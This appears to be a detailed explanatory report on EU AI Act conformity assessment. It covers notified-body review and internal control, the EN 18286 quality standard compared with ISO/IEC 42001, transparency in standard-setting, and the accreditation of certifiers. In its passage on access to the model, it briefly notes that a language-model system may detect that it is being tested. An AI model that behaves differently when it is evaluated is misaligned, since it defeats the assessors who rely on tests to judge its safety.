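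The body checks whether the quality system meets Article 17 and gives a reasoned decision. It separately examines the technical documentation for the face recognition system. Where relevant, the company must give the body full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary. The body could then check whether the test photographs include enough dark-skinned women, or whether they came from well-lit passport offices even though the stadium's gates are dark in winter. It can also require the company to provide more evidence or run more tests.

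Access to the model itself is harder to get. The notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only if it needs to do so to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and gives reasons for its request. Its access is also subject to the law on trade secrets. These limits may not matter much for face recognition, because a laboratory can measure how often a system confuses two people without seeing its parameters. They would matter more for a system built on a language model that may detect that it is being tested. An assessor would then have a good reason to examine the model early, but would first have to show that outside testing was not enough.

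If the system passes, the notified body issues a *Union technical documentation assessment certificate*. Under Article 44, the certificate can last up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for AI in an Annex I product. The body can extend it after a reassessment, each time up to the same limit. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again, and the body must explain what was wrong with the data. The provider can appeal against a notified body's decision.

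The notified body continues to oversee the provider after issuing a certificate. It periodically audits the quality management system, can visit the places where the provider designs and tests its systems, and may run new tests on a certified system. Annex VII doesn't specify how often it must audit. The provider must tell the body about planned changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider itself decides whether its changes need a new assessment.

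### Can the face recognition company avoid a notified body?

Under Article 43(1), a biometrics provider can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it has used harmonised standards or common specifications to show that its system meets Articles 8 to 15. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. The provider must use a notified body if neither exists, or if it has applied a standard only in part.

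On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286:2026 in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The article describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI. The public draft, CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025), is subtitled "Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes", and Article 17 of the Act sets the requirements for such a system. A company could fully comply with this standard and still have no agreed way to show that its face recognition is accurate enough. As long as EN 18286 is the only cited standard and there are no common specifications, the company needs a notified body.

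Article 43(1) ties the choice between internal control and a notified body to standards used in demonstrating compliance with Articles 8 to 15, so a standard on another subject can't make internal control available. A lawyer could argue for a more literal reading, since the article demands a notified body where harmonised standards "do not exist", and one now exists that the company has applied in full. But that reading would produce the odd result that a well-organised company could assess its own face recognition system without a common standard for the system itself.

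Whether a biometrics provider may assess itself will be less certain if the Commission cites standards on some of Articles 8 to 15 but not the rest. For regulated products, Article 43(3) expressly requires standards that cover all the requirements in those articles before a manufacturer can forgo third-party assessment. Article 43(1) doesn't use the word "all", so a biometrics provider might claim the right to assess itself once it has applied every available standard, even if none deals with human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 43* page, whose summary isn't legally binding, says that a notified body is necessary where standards "are not fully applied", which doesn't settle the question. It is safer to use a notified body when a standard is missing, because otherwise neither a standard nor an outside assessor would have addressed that requirement.

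The Official Journal has listed EN 18286, but it appears not to have listed any standard on Articles 8 to 15 by early December 2026. Work on the standards was still drawing complaints in late November, when the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request that the Commission make the work more open. The company doesn't have to complete its assessment until December 2027, so it should check the Official Journal again before it commits to a route. It would be unwise to count on the easier route, because a provider that starts looking for a notified body in autumn 2027 may face a long wait.

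If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the provider can't choose its notified body, and the market surveillance authority responsible for those users fills that role. This keeps commercial certifiers away from sensitive police systems, but the authority may later have to investigate a system it approved. If the relevant standards become available, a provider to the police can still choose internal control, because the rule applies only when a notified body is involved.

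### The product-law route: diagnostic software

EU medical-device law puts software that informs diagnosis, such as software for finding early lung cancer on CT scans, in class IIa or higher. Devices in those classes already need a third-party assessment by a notified body, which also makes the software high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

Under Article 43(3), the company follows the medical-device procedure, and its notified body checks the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 during the same assessment. The company can put the AI evidence in the technical file it already keeps and sign a single declaration of conformity. If both one of these laws and Annex III cover a product, the product law again determines the procedure.

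Under Annex VII, the notified body can also ask for the training data and, as a last resort, the model. If the company trained the software on scans from two hospitals with mostly older male patients, the body could find the data unsuitable for a screening programme that includes women in their fifties. The company would then have to retrain the software before applying again.

The amended article also requires an assessment of the provider's quality system, followed by surveillance. This fills a gap that *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) found by mapping the procedures in the product laws, many of which let a notified body examine a product without auditing the organisation behind it. Examining only the product may be enough for a pressure vessel, but a system that keeps learning can become biased or less accurate after the inspection,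 and the outcome then depends on how its maker monitors and corrects it. The final law requires both the quality-system assessment and the technical checks. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus had dropped the technical checks, which, the paper warned, would have allowed some assessments to cover only the organisation.

The route has other gaps. Whether AI in a product is high-risk depends on whether the product law requires a third-party assessment, and most of those laws were written before anyone considered AI. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which need no such assessment even when they carry a high risk. AI used as a safety component in an exempt device falls outside the high-risk rules, so neither Articles 8 to 15 nor the provider's duties apply. The loophole could grow if AI makes it cheap to tailor medical software to a single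 patient.

Some of the AI Act's requirements may also no longer apply to the company by August 2028. The Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that limit the Act's requirements where a product law already gives equal or better protection. Makers of medical devices will probably press for these limits to be broad. How much AI-specific checking the notified body must do depends on what the Commission accepts as equivalent.

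### Manufacturers that can choose, and machinery

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues give toys and certain watercraft as examples. The original Act classified AI in a product as high-risk only if the product "is required" to undergo a third-party assessment, so a manufacturer that had followed the standards could argue that its product required no such assessment and that its AI was therefore not high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argued that classification should ignore the option to avoid a notified body, because Article 43(3) would otherwise set conditions for a case that could never arise.

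Under the amended Article 43(3), classifying a product's AI as high-risk does not take away the manufacturer's choice of procedure, which supports this reading. A toy maker whose product law offers the choice can therefore assess a high-risk system without a notified body, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of Articles 8 to 15. Until these exist, makers of toys with high-risk AI cannot use this option. The added checks of the quality system are written for a notified body to perform, which leaves it unclear who makes them when a manufacturer lawfully uses none. Presumably the manufacturer must make them itself.

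The Omnibus moved the EU's machinery regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery such as a factory robot with an AI safety system. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards cited under the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery regulation's AI requirements.

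The machinery regulation isn't obviously less strict. Jacobs and colleagues point out that it requires third-party assessment of machines whose safety functions depend on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Robot makers gain a single set of rules, but they won't know how strict the AI part is until the Commission writes it.

### The three systems side by side

The table assumes that the rules and the cited standards stay as they are.

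| | CV-screening tool | Face recognition at a stadium | Software for finding lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason it is high-risk | Employment use in Annex III | Biometric use in Annex III | Medical device that needs a notified body |
| Obligations start | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Route | Internal control, Annex VI | Notified-body review, Annex VII | Medical-device procedure with AI checks, Article 43(3) |
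| Outsider sees the training data before launch | No | Yes, where relevant | Yes, where relevant |
| Longest validity of a certificate | No certificate | Four years | Five years |
| Number beside the CE marking | None | The notified body's | The notified body's |
| Entry in the AI Act's database | Yes | Yes | No, the duty covers only Annex III |

In exceptional cases, Article 46 lets an authority authorise the use of a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete, for reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health, according to FPF's manual for providers, *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025). The provider must still complete the assessment without undue delay.

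### When the AI Office is responsible

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, a role in some assessments. Under the amended Article 75(1), the office alone enforces the Act for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that of another company in the same group, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

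Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment these systems need. The provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the work to a notified body acting on its behalf and can withdraw it immediately if the body does it badly. Because the provider doesn't choose the notified body, as it normally would under Annex VII, it has one less way to seek a lenient assessor, although it still pays the body directly.

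The new power will cover very few systems at first. Biometrics is the only part of Annex III that can need a notified body, and AI in Annex I products is outside the office's authority unless it belongs to a very large platform or search engine. The power would apply, for example, to a model developer that sold its own emotion recognition system for market research, or to a large social network that built face recognition into its service. It could become much more important if the Commission extended third-party assessment to other uses.

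The CV firm licenses its model from an unrelated company, so a national authority will supervise the firm's tool. If the model's developer launched a rival CV tool, the AI Office would supervise that one. Both companies would still assess their own tools under Annex VI, but the two authorities might disagree about what makes a CV tool fair.

### Should providers assess themselves?

Systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas go through internal control, the procedure set out in Annex VI. They include systems that help decide who gets a job, a university place, a loan or asylum. Jacobs and colleagues criticise Annex VI because it involves no third party and requires only one check of the quality system, whereas Annex VII requires periodic audits. A firm could have good procedures on the day it signs its declaration and abandon them a month later. All four work for the German accreditation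 body DAkkS, which would have more work if the law required more outside assessment, though their article states that it doesn't necessarily reflect the body's views. Their description of the two annexes is nonetheless accurate.

Recital 125 of the Act calls for limiting third-party assessment outside regulated products, at least in the early years, because professional certifiers have their experience in product safety and systems such as CV tools pose different kinds of risk.

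An assessment body that has spent decades on lifts knows little about discrimination in hiring, and a compulsory review by people who can't judge the results would add cost and false reassurance. But a firm assessing its own CV-screening system may know just as little about discrimination, and it also has a launch date and customers waiting. A shortage of competent assessors is a better reason to begin with a few uses, perhaps those in which a mistake can lose someone a job or a home, than to exempt all seven areas at once.

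Supporters of internal control can also point to enforcement after launch. Market surveillance authorities can demand the CV firm's documentation and its training, validation and test data. They can also demand the source code if they give reasons and other checks have been insufficient. They can order the firm to correct the tool or withdraw it from the market. Fines for breaching a provider's duties go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for a small or medium-sized firm the limit is the lower of the two. If the CV firm has a turnover of €8 million, it risks a fine of at most €240,000, which would be a serious loss but probably a smaller one than losing its largest customers.

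The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises. Under the European Union's text of the Omnibus, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. A model developer with its own CV tool would therefore face an inspector with far more resources than many national authorities, even though nobody outside the company had examined the tool before launch.

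These powers give a firm that expects an inspection a reason to take the internal assessment seriously and keep a file that an outsider could follow. But they work only if somebody notices a problem. A rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, not the scores of the other 300 people, and the employer sees a plausible shortlist. Anyone can complain to the authority, but few applicants will have grounds to suspect the tool. An equality body can request the firm's documentation through the market surveillance authority. The firm must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, but it will report discrimination only if its monitoring finds it.

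The authorities could find more problems if they did not wait for complaints. The EU database will list registered CV tools, and each year the authorities could pick a few at random and repeat the providers' tests on new job applications. This would cost far less than reviewing every tool before launch, and no provider could be sure of avoiding a check. But the checks would require staff and expertise that many countries may not have in time, since the slow creation of national authorities was one of the reasons for postponing the obligations.

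Random checks would also help the Commission decide whether to extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the other seven areas, which Article 43(6) lets it do without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for more work. Nobody can measure the effect of internal control before providers have to use it in December 2027. After that, the most useful evidence would be how often an authority's own test of a CV tool gives a worse result than the one in the provider's file.

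## Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the AI Act, and what EN 18286 adds

Under internal control, the CV firm must first check that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the AI Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough to pass this check, because the European Commission examined that standard for this purpose and rejected it. A separate European standard, EN 18286:2026, now serves this purpose. If the firm is already certified to ISO/IEC 42001, it can reuse much of its existing work on roles, training and document control, but it will have to build most of the parts that connect its management system to the law and to the tool.

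### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission explained its decision in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differ fundamentally in their definitions of "risk" and in the aims of their management systems.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, and the firm looks for risks to its own objectives, such as a late launch. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Launching a hiring tool late harms no applicant, so it isn't a risk under the Act. A tool that marks down applicants with Polish names does pose one, even if every employer is satisfied with it.

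The impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 covers applicants, but the firm decides how much harm to accept. The Act also leaves many numerical limits to the provider, so the two differ less than the Commission's wording suggests. But under the Act, the provider must be able to defend its limits to an authority as adequate protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier doesn't require this of the firm.

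ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act also differ in scope. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation or part of one, whereas the Act's duties apply to each high-risk system. The public draft of EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), from the European committee on AI standards, CEN/CLC JTC 21, follows the Act. It defines the scope of the management system as a set of AI systems and the boundaries around them. It defines quality as the characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, and notes that ISO 9001's concept also includes customers' expectations.

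Another objection, probably the most serious, is that a firm can exclude controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 if it gives reasons. The standards specialist Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a harmonised standard may not let a provider choose controls in this way. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards likewise calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. If the presumption of conformity attached to ISO/IEC 42001, authorities would have to presume that two firms complied even if one had adopted the control on testing and the other had excluded it.

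### From the request to the Official Journal

The Commission first asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, seven months before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. According to Leon Smith, the Commission's AI Office pointed out in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't completely match the Act as adopted, and work on a new standard was approved that October.

The European Commission's revised request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), allows harmonised standards to draw fully or partly on ISO and IEC standards, but only if these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and obligations. The request covers ten areas, and standards for quality management must cover every element of Article 17. The Commission gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 August 2025, just under ten weeks, although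 they had reported significant delays the previous September.

The draft went out for public comment on 30 October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval of EN 18286 to June 2026, while the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July. The two dates may refer to different procedural steps. On 14 October the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and from then on it could support a presumption of conformity.

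EN 18286 gives providers an agreed text for a duty that they previously had to interpret alone. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates this when it says that the standard "changes everything", because the standard deals mainly with one article of the Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 is still in use in Europe, and *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, from the data-protection site Dr. Datenschutz, reports that a German version is now available. European bodies can also adopt an international standard under an "EN" number, as CEN plans to do with ISO/IEC 42006. Neither a translation nor an EN number alone creates a presumption of conformity, though buyers could easily misread the number as doing so.

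### What Annex ZA covers

A harmonised standard for the AI Act contains an Annex ZA, a table that matches the standard's clauses to articles of the law. The presumption of conformity covers only what this table lists. The details below come from the October 2025 draft of EN 18286. JTC 21 revised the text before publication, so a provider needs to check the annex in the published edition.

The draft's table lists all 13 points of Article 17(1), from the compliance strategy in point (a) to the accountability framework in point (m). It also lists Article 72, on monitoring after a system goes on the market.

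EN 18286 covers point (g), which requires a risk management system, only if the provider uses a system that complies with Article 9. The standard doesn't specify such a system, so a firm could follow every clause and still have no presumption that it manages the CV tool's risks properly.

The table marks Article 17(2), on adapting the system to the provider's size, as "not covered". The draft's introduction allows for differences in size, but a 60-person firm that shortens a procedure gets no presumption that the law permits the shorter version.

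The Commission requested full coverage of Article 11, on technical documentation, particularly in the quality management standard. The draft's stated coverage is limited to the article's first sentence, which requires the provider to write the documentation before launch and keep it up to date. The rest of the article governs what the documentation must contain and prove. The CV firm could therefore gain a presumption that it has the documentation, but not that the contents are sufficient.

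The presumption also depends on the citation. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An authority can also rebut the presumption in a particular case, for instance by showing that the firm wrote a test procedure but never used it.

It is also unclear whether the presumption of conformity extends to Article 17. It does according to the draft's Annex ZA, but according to the recitals of the 2025 request, the presumption covers Articles 9 to 15. A provider with a lot at stake should have a lawyer read the amended Act, the Implementing Decision and the published annex together.

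### The two standards compared

*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a set of slides from the certifier BSI, compares six requirements of Article 17 with what ISO/IEC 42001 provides. It leaves the ISO/IEC 42001 cell blank for three of them: the compliance strategy, reports of serious incidents, and communication with authorities. This slightly understates what the standard covers, because Annex A includes a control on planning how to tell users about incidents and another on working out what the organisation must report to interested parties. But neither control sets a deadline, and a firm can exclude both.

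The table goes through Article 17(1) point by point. In the ISO/IEC 42001 column, "control" means one of the optional controls in Annex A.

| Article 17(1) | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286, October 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Compliance strategy | No equivalent | Written strategy for meeting the Act, including how the provider handles changes |
| (b) Design | Control on specifying and documenting systems | Verifiable requirements for each system, derived from the law |
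| (c) Development and quality control | Controls on life-cycle processes | Test plans for each system, with limits for accepting the results |
| (d) Testing and validation | Control on verification and validation | Validation before launch and before later changes, even minor ones |
| (e) Standards and other solutions used | No equivalent | Record of how the provider meets each legal requirement, with evidence |
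| (f) Data management | Controls on the source, quality and preparation of data | Procedures from acquiring data to archiving or destroying it |
| (g) Risk management | Risk and impact assessments, judged by the firm's own criteria | A system that complies with Article 9, which the provider must find elsewhere |
| (h) Monitoring after launch | Evaluation of the management system, plus a control on monitoring AI in operation | Monitoring of each system until nobody uses it any more |
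| (i) Serious incidents | Control on telling users | Reports to authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| (j) Communication with authorities | General rules on communication, plus a control on reporting duties | Procedures for dealing with authorities and answering their requests |
| (k) Records | Control of documents | Documents written for auditors and available to authorities, with a technical file for each system |
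| (l) Resources | Resources, skills and controls on suppliers | Much the same, plus security of supply |
| (m) Accountability | Roles and duties of top management | Much the same, with responsibilities for each system and legal requirement |

EN 18286 overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 most in how an organisation runs itself and least in what it does with a particular product. JTC 21 adapted the EN 18286 passages on top management, policy, objectives and internal reporting of concerns from ISO/IEC 42001, and copied a passage on documenting nonconformities word for word.

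### What the certified CV firm still has to do

Suppose the firm's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the CV tool. The firm's job descriptions, training records, document version control, supplier checks and procedure for correcting faults need only modest changes. Its impact assessment is a good source for the risk management that Article 9 requires, and its data records will provide much of what point (f) requires.

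The compliance strategy is new. For each essential requirement, the firm must record whether it relies on a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, some other standard or its own solution. For either of the last two, it must justify the choice and provide evidence. Until the Commission cites standards on Articles 9 to 15, nearly every entry will need such a justification. Under accuracy, for example, the firm could enter its own limit of 10% on the share of strong applicants left off the shortlist, explain how it chose that limit, and attach the test report for version 4.2.

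The firm must then turn the law into complete, unambiguous and verifiable requirements for the tool. "The tool treats applicants fairly" is too vague to verify, so the firm could instead require that changing the first name changes the outcome for fewer than 1% of CVs. It would need more than one such requirement to deal with discrimination.

Validation could be the largest recurring cost. Under the draft, the firm must complete it before putting a modified system on the market, even if the modification isn't substantial. With monthly releases, that means 12 validations a year. The firm could keep most of them short if its plan explains which tests each kind of change needs. For changes the firm can plan in advance, the draft lists useful contents for the technical file, including test methods, acceptance limits and the combined effect of several changes. However, these contents are optional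 (the file "can" include them), so a firm could follow the draft and still have a vague plan.

The firm may already have technical documents for its customers. It now needs a file that demonstrates compliance to an authority and covers every version on the market. If a particular employer uses version 4.2, someone should be able to find the language model, test results and instructions for that version.

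Monitoring after launch is difficult because the employers, not the firm, can see whom the tool shortlisted and who got the job. If the firm can't detect problems without the employers' help, it must consider putting monitoring duties in its instructions for use. It could ask employers to compare shortlisting rates for men and women every quarter, if they may lawfully hold the data, and to report any gap above a stated limit. The draft also requires feedback from affected people, so rejected applicants need a way to contact the firm.

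Incident reporting needs a procedure that sets out who reports and by when. If the tool unlawfully discriminates against applicants with Polish names, that is a serious incident. Under Article 73 of the Act, a firm that learns of it on 3 March must report it to the authority as soon as it finds a causal link between the tool and the discrimination, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and by 18 March at the latest. The firm can send an incomplete report first. A plan written for ISO/IEC 42001 might only require someone to email the employer.

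### What the firm would lose by dropping ISO/IEC 42001

EN 18286 is not stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 in every respect. The draft doesn't require a separate assessment of a system's impact on individuals, groups and society, although the risk management system must address harm to people. The draft also recommends consulting those affected but doesn't require it, even though JTC 21 calls consultation "essential" in its example of an AI system for recruiting workers.

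ISO/IEC 42001 also requires internal audits. Draft EN 18286 requires planned reviews and suggests that they consider audit results, but it doesn't require the provider to audit itself. A small firm might welcome saving the money, but without internal audits it would lose its best chance to find faults before an authority does.

One clause of the draft EN 18286 requires continual improvement, but a later one only recommends it. CEN-CENELEC's description of the published standard mentions defining, implementing and maintaining the quality management system, but no longer mentions improving it. This fits the AI Act, which requires compliance but not steady progress beyond it. ISO/IEC 42001 requires continual improvement without qualification. It also covers AI that a firm only uses, such as a chatbot for its sales staff.

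### Overlap percentages

Certifiers and consultants have a commercial reason to tell clients how much of EN 18286 they already meet. Such figures prove little unless the seller explains the method. BSI's slides rate the overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 as "high" in all six areas listed, but the list omits product realisation and operation, which involve most of the new work. Naderi and colleagues call the ratings their own assessment and describe the match as weakest for product-level controls. In their other comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 provides nothing for three of the six needs and only part of what the other three require. A single overlap figure could therefore be 100% or 0%, depending on which slide it came from.

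The slides also give percentages for a different question, whether providers of AI that isn't high-risk can use EN 18286. They class 47% of the standard as "fully assessable", 37% as needing reinterpretation, and 16% as a regulatory core that has little meaning for such providers. These figures are close to a plain count of the entries in each category (15, 13 and 5). Such a count gives a short clause on resources the same weight as the entire compliance strategy. The CV firm should ask anyone who quotes a percentage what they counted, how they weighted it, and whether they included controls that the firm has excluded.

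### The standard, the certificate and the legal assessment

The CV firm can follow EN 18286 without paying for certification, because the presumption of conformity comes from following the cited standard. BSI's slides make this less clear by describing *certification* to EN 18286 as a possible route to presumed conformity. A certificate may help convince an employer or an authority that the firm follows the standard. But if the firm abandons its procedures a month after the audit, it loses the basis for the presumption even though it still holds the certificate.

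A certificate to EN 18286 doesn't replace the legal assessment. The standard helps the CV firm with the first check under internal control, on its quality management system, but the firm must still make the other two checks, on the tool itself, and sign the EU declaration of conformity. The stadium's face recognition supplier still needs a notified body where the law requires one, even if it has a certificate.

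BSI states on another slide that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI in the EU will have to undergo a third-party assessment. That is wrong for the CV firm and for most other uses in Annex III. BSI sells both certification and AI testing, so a client should check such claims against the Act before buying either.

### A European or an international standard

Industry has a reasonable case for reusing ISO/IEC 42001. A firm that sells in Dublin and Tokyo would prefer one management system, one set of documents and one audit. If buyers outside the EU ask for ISO/IEC 42001 while the Act points to EN 18286, the firm has to maintain both, which is a heavier burden for small firms than for large ones. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, from the law firm CMS, argues that most organisations can "adapt rather than rebuild". The passages that JTC 21 took from ISO/IEC 42001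 support this for the general management clauses. The comparison of the two standards in draft EN 18286 is weaker support, because it mostly matches headings and shows no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the compliance strategy or the clause on operation and control.

JTC 21 could have adapted ISO/IEC 42001 with European additions, which the draft allows for harmonised standards. But it would have had to change the definition of risk, make optional controls compulsory and tie the scope to individual systems. Little of the original would have remained except the general management clauses, which JTC 21 borrowed anyway. The separate standard therefore seems justified, even though it costs international firms more.

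The standards programme for the AI Act still includes some international standards, such as ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, and ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating systems that process language. Technical methods like these are presumably easier to reuse under EU law than a management system built around an organisation's own objectives.

### Who writes the rules

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objects to how CEN and CENELEC write the standards. Its complaint led the European Ombudsman to open an inquiry in September 2025 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI standards process faces probe*, 2025). The group says a few large companies dominate the committee, JTC 21, and wants it to publish its experts' affiliations, its minutes and working documents, and the names of the clients consultants represent.

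CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. Their rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended. The Commission had seven officials registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. It told the Ombudsman that it held no official figures on how many experts came from industry, and that the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

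The Commission's best evidence against the charge of corporate domination is a March 2025 questionnaire. According to the Commission, more than half of JTC 21's experts were independents or came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia. This doesn't settle the matter, because an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, the kind of expert the complaint was about. A headcount doesn't show who has time to attend every meeting and draft the text, either. The Commission also argues that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards.

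Outsiders have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, convenes the working group for the quality management standard. The consumer body ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the confederation €366,000, but this money has to cover all their standards work, not just AI.

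In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets this as applying only once a standard has been cited, so it should now disclose EN 18286 on request. It would refuse access to the minutes and earlier contributions, to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission points out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but people may still never learn who argued for making consultation a recommendation instead of a requirement.

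In April 2026 the Ombudsman called for a meeting with Commission staff to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations (Anjinho, 2026). The case record published with the Commission's reply lists the outcome on 25 November as no finding of maladministration (European Commission, 2026). Two days later the European Ombudsman nevertheless announced a request that the Commission make the development of AI standards more transparent. The finding and the request are compatible, since the Commission could have followed rules that allow too much secrecy.

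The case for transparency is stronger than the accusation of corporate dominance, partly because nobody can test the accusation without knowing whom the experts work for. The Commission could change the rules through its proposed regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the industry-oriented think tank OpenForum Europe welcomes the proposal.

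### The standards still to come

EN 18286 is meant to work with companion standards. Naderi and colleagues still listed the main ones as drafts in July 2026.

| Subject | Draft | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
| Quality and governance of data | prEN 18284 | 10 |
| Managing bias | prEN 18283 | Supports 10 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12 to 14 |
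| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |

The division of subjects may have changed. The title of a July 2026 version offered by a standards shop, iTeh's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is "Part 1: Logging" and does not mention transparency or human oversight. The programme also includes standards on evaluating computer vision and on conformity assessment. The latter is supposed to cover both providers that assess themselves and those that use an outside body.

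It isn't surprising that the quality management standard came first, since a committee can agree that a provider needs a test procedure long before it agrees on what the test should measure. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, list random variation in AI systems' behaviour and their dependence on data among the reasons AI is hard to standardise.

The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the request may need an extension. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications but was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. The CV firm can already use the drafts on bias and data as a guide, but a draft creates no presumption of conformity. The firm should therefore list them in its compliance strategy as "other technical specifications"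 and supply its own evidence.

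## Accrediting and designating the bodies that assess

Accreditation can assure an employer who reads the CV firm's certificate that the certifier is competent, even if the employer has never heard of it. Designation as a notified body lets a certifier carry out assessments that EU law requires. Holding one status does not give a body the other. BSI, the British certifier, has both, but for different work. Three accreditation bodies have accredited it to certify AI management systems, and its Dutch arm is a notified body for medical devices.

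### How an accreditation body examines a certifier

ISO/IEC 17011 sets the rules for accreditation bodies, and the steps of accreditation resemble those of an audit. A certifier applies, naming the standard and the offices it wants the accreditation to cover. In the United States, ANAB publishes the names of applicants for management-system accreditation and invites comments. It answers every comment that arrives within 30 days of the application, so a certifier's unhappy clients can object early.

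The accreditation body then reviews the certifier's documents. On the form that India's NABCB uses for AI management systems, the certifier fills in part of the checklist and NABCB's assessors complete the rest. The form has room for two rounds of replies. This review can show that the certifier has a procedure for choosing auditors who understand machine learning, but not that the certifier follows it.

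Assessors visit the certifier's office and read client files. If they picked the CV firm's file, they could check how the certifier arrived at 8.5 auditor days, who on the team knew about language models, and whether the person who granted the certificate had taken no part in the audit.

Assessors also accompany the certifier's auditors on visits to clients, a practice called *witnessing*. At the CV firm, an assessor might watch the auditors trace version 4.2 from proposal to release, judging the auditors' work rather than the firm's. If the firm's fairness test used only 50 invented CVs and no auditor asks why, the assessor should write that down.

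Witnessing is probably the most informative step, but auditors know when an assessor is watching, and a certifier can send its best people. A new certifier also needs clients before an assessor can watch it audit one, so its first clients pay for an audit by a certifier not yet accredited for the work.

People who took no part in the assessment decide whether to grant accreditation, and the certifier must deal with any nonconformities. The accreditation body then keeps checking the certifier, and can suspend the accreditation, withdraw it or reduce its scope. ISO/IEC 17011 allows a cycle of up to five years, with an assessment at least every two years, so a certifier may be assessed less often than it audits its own clients.

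An assessor accrediting a laboratory watches a test instead of an audit. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate methods they develop themselves, which matters for AI because few ready-made tests exist. An assessor watching the name test could ask how the laboratory selected its 628 CVs, whether two technicians would count the same failures, and what the laboratory would do if the supplier changed the language model halfway through the test. Accreditation for this test would not cover a comparison of shortlisting rates unless the laboratory had also shown it could carry one out.

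Accreditation bodies have had to learn about AI too. UKAS, the British one, formed a technical advisory committee to define good practice in certifying AI management systems, and hired specialists on contract. In autumn 2025 it was witnessing audits in the UK, the United States, China and India.

### How a certificate travels

*Peer evaluation* is meant to give a buyer in Singapore a reason to trust an accreditation body in London. A team from other accreditation bodies visits the one under evaluation, reads its files and goes along on its assessments. These can include witnessed audits, where the team observes how the body's assessor evaluates the auditors. If the accreditation body passes, it can sign a mutual recognition arrangement with the others.

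Regional groups organise much of this work, including the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) and, in the Asia Pacific region, APAC. APAC is the largest such group, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*. The worldwide organisation, Global ACI, evaluates the regional groups. A group without its recognition can't take part in the international system or offer its members international acceptance, according to *International recognition* by IAAC, the group for the Americas.

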